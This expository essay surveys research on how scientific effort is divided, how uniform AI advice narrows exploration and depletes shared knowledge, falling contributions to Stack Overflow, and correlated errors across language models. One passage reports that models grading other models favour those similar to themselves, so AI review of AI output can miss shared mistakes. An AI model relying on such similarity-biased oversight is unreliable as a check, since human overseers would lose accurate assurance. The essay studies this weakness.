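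Kitcher thought this distinction alone didn't solve the problem. If a chemist wants only to hold true beliefs herself, she has the same reason to work on the likelier theory as to believe it, since developing a false theory will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Working on the less likely theory makes sense once she cares about what the whole community eventually finds out, or about something else, such as winning a prize.

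Sometimes everyone really should work on the favourite. In Kitcher's model of choosing between two theories, the better-supported one is true with probability q₁ and its rival with probability q₂ = 1 − q₁. If everyone develops the same theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems, which happens with probability p. With enough people on each theory, dividing is better when

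pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

If u₂ is half of u₁ and p is 0.8, the community should divide its effort if the forecast for the leading theory is below 70%. At 90%, it should put everyone on the leading theory. A forecast close to 50% is therefore a poor reason to concentrate effort, but a ranking that shows only which theory is ahead doesn't distinguish it from a forecast of 90%.

### Whether competition for credit spreads effort

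Real scientists also want recognition, and Kitcher showed that this can make them divide their work without anyone telling them to. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all fifty chemists use the better method, each has about a 1% chance of the prize. The first to switch has a 2.9% chance, because nobody else is using the other method. Chemists keep switching until it no longer improves their chances, which happens at a 33/17 split. Although nobody is trying to help the community, it then succeeds with probability 0.73, almost as often as under the best possible split.

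This doesn't work as well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher's second success function rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each method reaches its full chance of success once 15 chemists use it. A lone chemist who leaves the better method has only a 0.4% chance of the prize, so nobody leaves. The community's chance of success stays at 50%, although it could reach 80% with at least 15 chemists on each method. If a laboratory of three switched together, each member would have slightly more than a 1% chance of the prize, and others would then have a reason to follow. For this reason Kitcher saw some benefit in laboratory directors who can decide what their whole group works on.

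Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used a similar model to explain why science gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He argues that this priority rule allocates people among research programmes, and does so especially well in some situations. The rule still attracts more people to the programme that is more likely to succeed, but anyone who joins a crowded programme is less likely to be first.

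The argument assumes that scientists know every project's success function and how many people are already working on it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project and were rewarded for their own contribution to a project's chance of success. When all of them could see what everyone else was doing, they divided their labour well, with a majority on the harder project. When they could see only colleagues within half the maximum distance, a majority chose the easier one. When they could see less than about 30% of that distance, nobody worked on the harder project, because they underestimated how crowded the easier one was and so overestimated how much they could add to it.

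Muldoon and Weisberg then let scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, while keeping their average estimate correct. This put up to 7% of them on the wrong project, and up to 12% when one project was much easier than the other. A shared forecast could help here by giving everyone the same estimate. If a website published each project's chance of success and the number of people working on it, scientists who wanted credit would have the information they need to spread out across projects. Publishing only the chances would leave the larger problem unsolved, since people would still crowd onto a project without realising how many others had done the same.

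Competition may also fail over time. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes a model by the economists Brock and Durlauf in which a theory becomes more attractive as more scientists adopt it. The community tends to settle on one theory, possibly an inferior one, and how much new evidence changes scientists' choices depends on how many had already adopted the theory. A forecast updated from published research could strengthen this tendency. A theory with a small early lead attracts more researchers, who publish more results in its favour, and the forecast for it rises, even if the neglected theory would have done equally well with as many researchers.

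*A Unified Model* also addresses where new theories come from. Kitcher's and Strevens's models fix the set of theories from the start, but in reality the people who develop existing theories could be inventing new ones instead. In the paper's simulation, a theory becomes more rewarding as more people work on it at the same time and less rewarding as contributions accumulate, so scientists gather around a theory, exhaust it and move on to new ones. Researchers can't use a forecast that lists only the existing theories to decide when to stop and look for another.

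The priority rule has drawbacks that these models leave out. *Novelty versus Replicability* (Romero, 2017) argues that the rule discourages scientists from repeating other people's experiments, since a replication comes second by definition. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) points out that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads through the community, so the rule can be unfair to scientists whose work spreads less easily.

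### How long a community should disagree

Researchers who work only on the approach they currently believe is best can settle permanently on the wrong one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who test whichever treatment they currently think is better and learn from the results of the colleagues they are connected to. For example, they might be deciding whether to treat stomach ulcers as a problem of excess acid or as a bacterial infection. If a few unlucky early trials persuade everyone that antibiotics don't work, nobody tests antibiotics again, so there is no new evidence to correct the mistake.

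Weisberg's *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) reports that Zollman's scientists reached the truth more often when they formed a ring, each seeing only two neighbours' results, than when everyone saw all the results. Unlucky results in one part of the ring took time to reach the rest, and meanwhile some scientists continued to test the better treatment. But when fully connected groups of ten did reach the truth, they were about five times as fast.

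In later work, Zollman found that very firm initial opinions can help a community in the same way as sparse connections, because scientists who hold them keep testing their favourite after others have given up. But when a community had both, its members never stopped disagreeing and so failed to settle on the truth. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for scientists to test the alternatives and then disappears.

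A shared forecast has much the same effect as connecting all researchers to one another, since evidence from one laboratory changes what all the others believe. Showing researchers such forecasts less often would not necessarily make them more accurate. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that sparse connections improved accuracy only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small experiments and treatments that were almost equally good. In easier cases, fully connected groups were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner. A real community can rarely tell in advance whether its problem is hard in this sense.

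The harm in Zollman's model also depends on scientists testing only the treatment they believe in. If a funding agency always paid a few laboratories to test the less popular treatment, evidence about it would continue to arrive, and everyone could share all results immediately with little risk of settling on the worse treatment. The community would still learn as quickly as a connected one does, and nobody would have to believe anything the evidence doesn't support.

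### Followers and mavericks

Scientists often choose among thousands of possible approaches, most of which nobody has tried. Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon represented these as 10,201 squares on a map, where nearby squares are similar approaches and the height of a square shows how significant its results would be. The map has two hills, and simulated scientists start in the flat areas and look for the hills. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to move uphill. "Followers" move to a neighbouring square that somebody has already explored if its results were better than their own. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited.

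A group of 200 followers found at least one summit in 60% of runs and both in only 12%. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited only 17% of the squares with significant results, while 400 mavericks visited 90% in 200 rounds. Followers also did worse than controls, so their way of learning from others was worse than not learning from them at all.

In a group of 400, replacing between 2% and 10% of the followers with mavericks first tripled and then quadrupled the number of approaches that the group tried, partly because followers moved into areas that the mavericks had opened up. Even when mavericks cost ten times as much to support as followers, groups of only mavericks did best, unless the budget was so small that they could search for only about 25 rounds. Weisberg had expected a mixed group to do best at that cost.

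Part of the mavericks' advantage comes from how the model measures success. It counts how many different significant squares the group has visited, and mavericks avoid squares that others have already visited. A second visit adds nothing to the count, although in real science it might reveal that the first result was wrong.

Other philosophers objected to the model itself. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued in 2015 that the original conclusions resulted from errors and that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They concluded that the model gave no good reason to divide labour between followers and mavericks. In more complicated landscapes, they also found reason to doubt the benefits of learning from others. That same year, Johanna Thoma attributed the model's conclusions to implausible restrictions on how far scientists could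 see and move. In her version, a group does best when some scientists explore new areas and others work near existing discoveries, provided that they can change approach fairly freely and know enough about what others are doing.

The claim that everyone should be a maverick has not held up well, and whether a mixture is best depends on details that are hard to measure in a real field. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025) criticises a common assumption in these models, that scientists with the same evidence agree on how good an approach is. In practice, one scientist might value precision and another breadth. Such disagreements could keep people on different approaches even if they all accepted the same forecast of what each approach would find.

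### When every researcher asks the same AI adviser

Some approaches work only in combination. In a hypothetical example, several teams predict harvests. A team that uses farm surveys and a simple statistical model scores 60 points. Replacing the surveys with satellite images lowers its score to 45, and replacing the model with a neural network lowers it to 50, but making both changes raises it to 90. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 60.

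*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 researchers facing a larger problem of this kind. Each approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible approaches, and the value of each choice depends on five others. This is called an NK landscape, where N is the number of choices and K is the number of others that each one depends on. In each round, a researcher can copy their most successful contact, ask an AI adviser, or change one choice at random. They adopt the new approach only if it is better than their current one.

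A non-personalised adviser gives everyone the same kind of answer, whatever else they are doing. In one version, it picks one of the ten most successful researchers and recommends four of that person's 20 choices. A personalised adviser tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommends the one that works best with the other 16 choices of the researcher it is advising.

The non-personalised adviser helped at first, and researchers who used it kept pace with those who had the personalised one. But their approaches soon became more alike than in a community without AI, and they settled on a worse solution. In another version, asking the AI replaced some of the researchers' own experiments, and the adviser always copied from the single most successful researcher. Communities with this adviser did worst in every setting. In later rounds, its advice rarely suited the people who received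 it, so they rejected it and lost a round in which they could have tried something themselves. In the harvest example, the adviser recommends satellite images to the team at 60 points because the leading team uses them. The team tries them with its simple model, scores 45 and goes back to its previous method.

Personalised advice worked best when researchers asked for it on a quarter of the available occasions. When they asked on three quarters, it also led to a worse long-run result, because the advice soon had nothing left to improve and researchers did little exploring of their own. At this higher rate, a mixed community did best, with half the researchers using a personalised adviser and half using none. The half with AI found good solutions early, while the other half kept exploring. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a community in which only half the researchers used the non-personalised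 adviser, which would be closer to a public forecast that some people ignore.

In a longer paper, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, the same group (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin) examined when uniform advice is harmful. They let the AI advise on ten of the 20 choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to run a clinical trial. They then varied how strongly the two groups of choices depended on each other. Uniform advice reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average. When at least 80% of the dependencies were within a group, the advice still improved the final result at low to moderate rates of use. When 70% or fewer were within a group, the advice made little difference at best, and frequent use made the result worse.

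A loss of diversity therefore isn't always harmful. When the AI's part of the problem is nearly separate from the rest, one good answer suits almost everybody, and researchers become more alike because they have all adopted it. The researchers' own skills also affect whether the benefit lasts. When the two parts were fully separate, uniform advice raised early results by more than 20% whether researchers could explore five of the 20 choices on their own or fifteen. After the community had settled, those who could explore only five often kept a small gain, while those who could explore fifteen frequently ended up worse off than without AI.

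Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, the AI copied a researcher picked at random from the top tenth instead of always copying the best one. This helped when the two parts of the problem were separate, but not when they depended on each other, because the advice still wasn't based on what the recipient was doing. The second remedy, personalised advice, helped in many more cases, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or even increased it slightly. It worked best when researchers did most of their own exploring among the choices that the AI couldn't advise on.

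The personalised adviser is a best case, though, because it knows everything about a researcher's approach and exactly what each change would achieve. Simulated researchers can also tell immediately whether advice is good. In real research, a team may follow bad advice for years before noticing, so uniform advice could do more damage than in the simulations. Most aggregated forecasts resemble the uniform adviser, because every reader gets the same number. For example, a forecast of a 70% chance that satellite images improve harvest predictions is an average over many teams. The chance might be 95% for teams with a neural network and 20% for the others.

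AI models that learn from one another's output also show a trade-off between early and late results. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of texts among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models and retrained them for ten rounds on text the models had produced together. A single model trained on all the texts did best at first, but the best number of models increased with the number of rounds.

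### Whether AI use narrows what scientists study

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist Molly Crockett warned of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers think they are considering every possible hypothesis but consider only those that their AI tools can test.

The largest measurement so far is consistent with this. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. They used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar topics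 are close together. When they compared equal-sized samples, the papers that used AI stretched 4.63% less far across this space than the papers that didn't. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think this leads to duplicated work. Among papers that cite a common source, the most similar pairs that don't cite each other are much closer in topic than the most similar pairs that do, which suggests that some teams are doing nearly the same research without knowing it.

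The samples show that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. They don't establish the claim in the paper's summary that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if scientists who take up AI give up other topics, and with AI in fewer than one paper in a hundred, the total effect up to 2025 can't have been large. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data is older technology, such as programs that classify images, and their results for language models are preliminary.

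They identify the availability of data as the cause, again not deference to a forecast. How much researchers used AI on a topic was strongly related to the amount of data available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity or funding. Researchers can end up on the same topics because their tools all need large datasets, even if they never ask an AI system which topic is most promising. A forecasting system that learns from past research could add to this, since it will have the most evidence in the same data-rich areas.

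In the data, AI papers were more concentrated than other papers but received almost twice as many citations per year. This differs from Kitcher's model, where a crowded method becomes less attractive because more people share the prize. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of this gap may reflect which scientists take up AI, but it persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. If a topic brings more citations even when it is crowded, competition for credit gives scientists little reason to leave it.

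## Whether people still gather evidence when a good forecast is free

A good free forecast gives people less reason to gather their own evidence, for example by visiting fields before a harvest.

### Why a price can't reveal everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) makes the classic argument that traders have less reason to pay for information as the market price becomes more accurate. Suppose a trader can spend $200 inspecting the fields to learn what a grain contract is really worth, and can then trade 100 contracts at the market price. If nobody else has inspected the fields, the price is typically off by $10, so she earns about $1,000. As more traders inspect the fields and trade on what they find, they push the price towards the right value. Once it is typically off by only $2, an inspection earns $200, which just covers its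 cost, so nobody else has a reason to pay for one.

If the price were always right, each inspector would lose $200 and stop. But with no inspectors, the price would again be off by $10 and inspecting would be profitable. The only stable outcome is in between, where the price is off by $2 and the profit from trading on that error covers the cost of inspecting. Grossman and Stiglitz called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

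In their full model, some traders buy the information and the others only watch the price. If a is the traders' aversion to risk and c the cost of the information, then in equilibrium

variance for those who see only the price / variance for those who bought the information = e^(2ac).

The variances measure how uncertain each group still is about the asset's return. If ac is 0.05, the variance is about 11% higher for people who rely on the price than for inspectors. Cheaper information brings the ratio closer to 1. Random trading, for example by farmers who sell because they need cash, doesn't change the ratio. It makes the inspectors' findings harder to infer from the price, so inspecting becomes more profitable and attracts just enough new inspectors to compensate. Without random trading, the price would reveal the inspectors' findings at once, and no equilibrium would exist.

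Someone can profit from finding an error in a market price, but finding one in a website's forecast may only improve her own decision. If an importer's own estimate has an error variance of 100, combining it with a published forecast whose variance is 4 gives a final variance 0.15 lower than the forecast alone. If the website improves its variance to 0.25, adding her estimate lowers the final variance by only 0.0006, about 250 times less. She would sensibly stop calling her contacts for information long before the forecast was perfect. If the website depends on such calls, its forecast will then get worse until calling becomes worthwhile again.

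### How good advice can deplete general knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a case in which a shortage of general knowledge makes people put less effort into learning. Suppose an importer needs to know something general, such as how drought affects yields, and something specific to her business, such as how much grain her customers will want. In the model, the specific knowledge is worthless without the general knowledge. Her effort teaches her about her own business and also adds a little to a stock of general knowledge that everyone can use later. She ignores this second benefit because her contribution is tiny.

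General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is the precision of the stock, meaning one divided by its error variance, then

1/(next X) = 1/(X + new evidence from everyone's effort) + drift.

An AI adviser now helps each importer with her specific question. Answering that question was her only reason to make an effort, so she puts in less effort, and the stock of general knowledge shrinks. Knowing her own business then becomes less useful, which reduces her effort further.

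The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, AI advice beyond a certain accuracy eventually makes general knowledge disappear, however much there was at the start. Below that accuracy, a community keeps a large stock of knowledge only if it starts with enough, and more accurate advice raises the amount it needs. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% lower reward would cut effort by about a third.

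If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such tipping point, but general knowledge still declines as advice gets more accurate. The table shows the model with an elasticity of 1 and invented values for everything else. A decision succeeds only if the importer's answers to both questions are within 1 unit of the truth. Without effort or AI, her precision on the specific question is 0.5. A unit of effort adds 1 to that precision and, if everyone makes it, 10 to the stock of general knowledge. Drift is 0.25.

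| Precision of AI advice | General question right, long run | Specific question right, long run | Both right when AI arrives | Both right, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 86% | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| 4 | 57% | 97% | 83% | 55% |
| 8 | 30% | over 99% | 86% | 30% |

At first, advice with a precision of 8 raises the success rate from 53% to 86%, because importers still have the old general knowledge. As that knowledge goes out of date, the success rate falls to 30%, even though the advice remains nearly perfect.

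Under a mild technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some level, which may be zero, and falls beyond it. Improving advice that is already good helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. For elasticities above 4, they therefore consider a policy of withholding AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then adding noise to the advice to keep its accuracy at the level that is best for long-run welfare.

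### Pooling what people know

Better pooling of people's general knowledge, by contrast, always raises long-run welfare in the model. More general knowledge makes the specific answer more useful, so people have more reason to make an effort. In the example with a precision of 4, if effort adds twice as much to the shared stock, long-run success rises from 55% to 63%. Better pooling also raises the threshold for collapse, but at large scales the threshold grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the pooling capacity.

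An aggregated forecast can pool general knowledge, as when a website combines importers' reports into a public harvest forecast. It can also replace the work that produced those reports, as when an AI agent tells each importer how many tonnes to buy. Many AI systems do both, and Acemoglu and colleagues model this case by letting pooling improve as advice becomes more accurate. With an elasticity of 1, general knowledge still vanishes at very high accuracy unless pooling capacity grows by at least about 65% for each unit of precision.

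The favourable result for pooling depends on why people gather evidence. Nobody in the model gathers evidence to answer the general question, so giving the answer away can't discourage anyone. But the ministry's analyst reads cables to estimate the chance of a ceasefire, the number the website publishes for free. Even a forecast that only pools human knowledge therefore replaces her effort. Pooling is safer when the evidence comes from people who would collect it anyway, such as farmers who test their soil to decide when to plant.

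### Whether people would stop making an effort

Acemoglu and colleagues assume the elasticity of effort rather than measure it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the model's pivotal unknown and expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and professional standards to maintain, and some people investigate out of curiosity. People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic.

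These are good reasons to doubt that whole professions are near a tipping point, but weaker reasons to dismiss the problem, since general knowledge declined in the table with an elasticity of only 1. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the elasticity by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. However, they define it as how much effort responds to AI accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to how much effort responds to rewards, so their estimate couldn't be compared directly with 4. They also doubt that any developer would deliberately make its advice less accurate if its competitors didn't.

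Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (2026), objects that everyone in the model is identical and makes one choice before the next generation takes over. Real generations overlap, and some older experts mainly teach, check and preserve what others need to know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who help raise and teach the young. AI advice wouldn't remove these experts' reason to work, so they would keep adding to general knowledge even if everyone else stopped.

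This objection matters a great deal in the worked example. At a precision of 8, a steady contribution worth less than 4% of what everyone supplied before AI would raise long-run success from 30% to 56%, slightly above the rate without AI. A small group of experts could prevent most of the loss because the first bits of general knowledge are so valuable. But new experts have to be trained, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks disrupts the transfer of skills from experienced workers to novices.

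### When AI agents gather the evidence

AI systems could also supply general knowledge themselves. Kallel and El Louadi call the assumption that they don't the model's weakest, citing the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. This criticism applies only to the main version of the model, because Acemoglu and colleagues also present an extension with a constant flow of "synthetic data", new knowledge that AI produces without human effort.

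This flow has the same mathematical effect as the contribution from Robbins's experts. General knowledge no longer falls to zero. More synthetic data raises both the stock of general knowledge and human effort, although more accurate advice still lowers them. If AI supplied as much general knowledge as people did before it arrived, long-run success at a precision of 8 would stay at about 86%.

Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. A harvest forecast can't be checked until the harvest, so an AI agent can't improve it just by generating more forecasts. An agent that reads published crop reports pools evidence others gathered, while one that analyses new satellite images or phones farmers adds new evidence. If such agents cut the cost of an inspection from $200 to $20, the typical error in the grain price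 would fall from $2 to 20 cents, but somebody would still have to gain at least $20 from each inspection to make it worthwhile.

### What has happened to public contributions

The best evidence that AI reduces contributions to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average relative to the other sites, and by about 25% towards the end. Questions alone fell by 10%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

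ChatGPT replaced useful posts as well as worthless ones. The votes posts received hardly changed, and experts posted about 15% less, while first-time users posted 8% less. Posting about widely used programming languages fell more, as one would expect if people stopped posting where AI answers were best. The researchers regard the 25% estimate as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too.

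The later decline was much larger. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 109,120 new questions in November 2022, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. Not all of the decline is due to AI, since the monthly number had almost halved between its 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. Many programmers blame the site's harsh treatment of beginners.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions disappeared first. In a sample of Python questions that they sorted with an AI model, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% within three years of ChatGPT's release, while basic questions nearly vanished. If those percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200, so their conclusion that harder knowledge has persisted is true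 only of its share. Skilled contributors are leaving as well. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

People may ask fewer public questions without learning less. A programmer who solves a problem with an AI assistant may learn just as much, but the solution stays in a private chat. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that its critics confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. That is fair for existing answers, but it doesn't explain where the public will find answers to new problems. Some of those answers may be appearing on other public sites, since Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline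 on Reddit.

Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, looked for a similar change on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Among about 38,000 freelance developers, those who produced more in a quarter also tended to participate more in public discussions. This association was about 44% weaker after mid-2022, and the largest changes were in asking for help and fixing errors. In a survey of 237 of the developers, the timing of the weakening matched when each person said they had started using AI. Jiang does not claim to prove that AI caused the change.

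None of these studies measures whether forecasters gather less evidence. If a ministry cancelled its analysts' field visits because a website's forecast was good enough, the change would not appear in data from Stack Overflow or GitHub. Testing for this would require records of what organisations spent on their own investigations before and after they began using a shared forecast.

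## Evidence on whether AI models make the same mistakes and whether people adopt them

A ministry that distrusts one AI model's forecast can consult another company's model, but this helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Even widely shared mistakes do little damage to human forecasts unless people adopt them. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly with models that are now outdated.

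### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models' multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Good models often agree because they are both right, so they took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, and the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The two results are similar after accounting for chance, since agreement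 was 40% of the way from chance to complete agreement on Helm and 34% of the way on Hugging Face.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. According to the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The rate was 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average and 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate.

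Accurate models may share errors because they have learned the same misconceptions, or because the questions they still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models that agree on the right answer will also be counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues compared the models with random choice but not with people, who also tend to choose the same tempting option when they get a question wrong. Agreement above chance therefore doesn't show that models share errors more than people do.

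In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

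A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right on 94% if the models' errors had been independent, after allowing for some pairs being harder for all the models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

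Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation. Pairs from the same company averaged only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different companies, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people on tasks like this. That implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 among people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among the models. But the comparison favours people because their majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make can't appear in the data. If all nine models choose an answer that 40 of the 100 people also chose, all nine may count as wrong together.

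A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), tested 15 models and had a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this overstates the models' combined knowledge, since one of the 15 will sometimes be right by luck. A user can identify the best model only by testing the models on questions with known answers.

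### Allowing for accuracy

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of model similarity that uses every question and corrects for the models' accuracy. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average of this sum over all questions is the observed agreement, A.

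They compare this with the agreement E that they would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

similarity = (A − E)/(1 − E).

A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models might agree on 90% of questions with four options. If both are 90% accurate, their expected agreement is 81% and their similarity is 0.46. If both are 50% accurate, their expected agreement is 33% and their similarity is 0.85. Using probabilities also keeps near-ties from counting as large disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives "yes" a 49% probability and one that gives it 51% may choose opposite answers, but their probabilities are nearly the same.

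Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Results from a few models with an unusual internal architecture gave little reason to think that changing the architecture would be enough to restore diversity. The researchers consider the cause an open question.

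They also had nine models mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). A ministry that asks a second model to review the first one's forecast may therefore get approval because the two share a mistake.

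Both leaderboard studies date from the first half of 2025. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes than the models in those studies, but their mistakes are more alike.

### What a correlation of 0.77 between forecast errors means

Shared mistakes are much harder to measure on forecasting questions than on quiz questions, which have fixed answers, because the outcome of a forecasting question depends partly on luck. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search, on the 568 Metaculus questions mentioned earlier, and defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

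The correlation is striking, but much of it may have nothing to do with mistakes. An error of this kind has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − true chance) + (true chance − outcome).

A forecast's error is the gap between the forecast and the event's true chance, plus the gap between that chance and the outcome. Only the first gap is the forecaster's mistake. The second is luck, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the question. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters each give 50% plus their own independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the luck is 0.25 and the variance of the noise is 0.01, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though they share no mistakes. With twice as much noise, the correlation would fall to 0.86, so the errors of two independent forecasters become more correlated as the forecasters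 get better.

No forecaster can eliminate the error caused by this luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b still has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 50%. Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, has a related problem. The researchers defined a model's error as its rating minus a human rating, so any quirk in the human rating affects every model's error.

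Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. The three models' errors have an average variance of about 0.16 and an average covariance of about 0.125. The Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, which gives an idea of how much of both numbers is luck. Subtracting 0.084 from each leaves a correlation of about 0.5. This calculation assumes that the community's misses are unrelated to the gap between the models and the community, which isn't quite true. On 27% of the questions, for instance, all three models were so confident and correct that Spiro suspected they had seen the outcome in training. (Leaving these questions out raised his average correlation slightly, to 0.78.)

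Some of the remaining correlation may arise because the models couldn't read the news. All three would have missed the same late developments, while Metaculus forecasters could keep updating their forecasts. A search tool might reduce the correlation, or the models might all find the same articles.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Across 568 questions, luck would typically shift such an average by only about 1 point. A correlation doesn't capture this error, because raising all of a model's forecasts equally doesn't change it.

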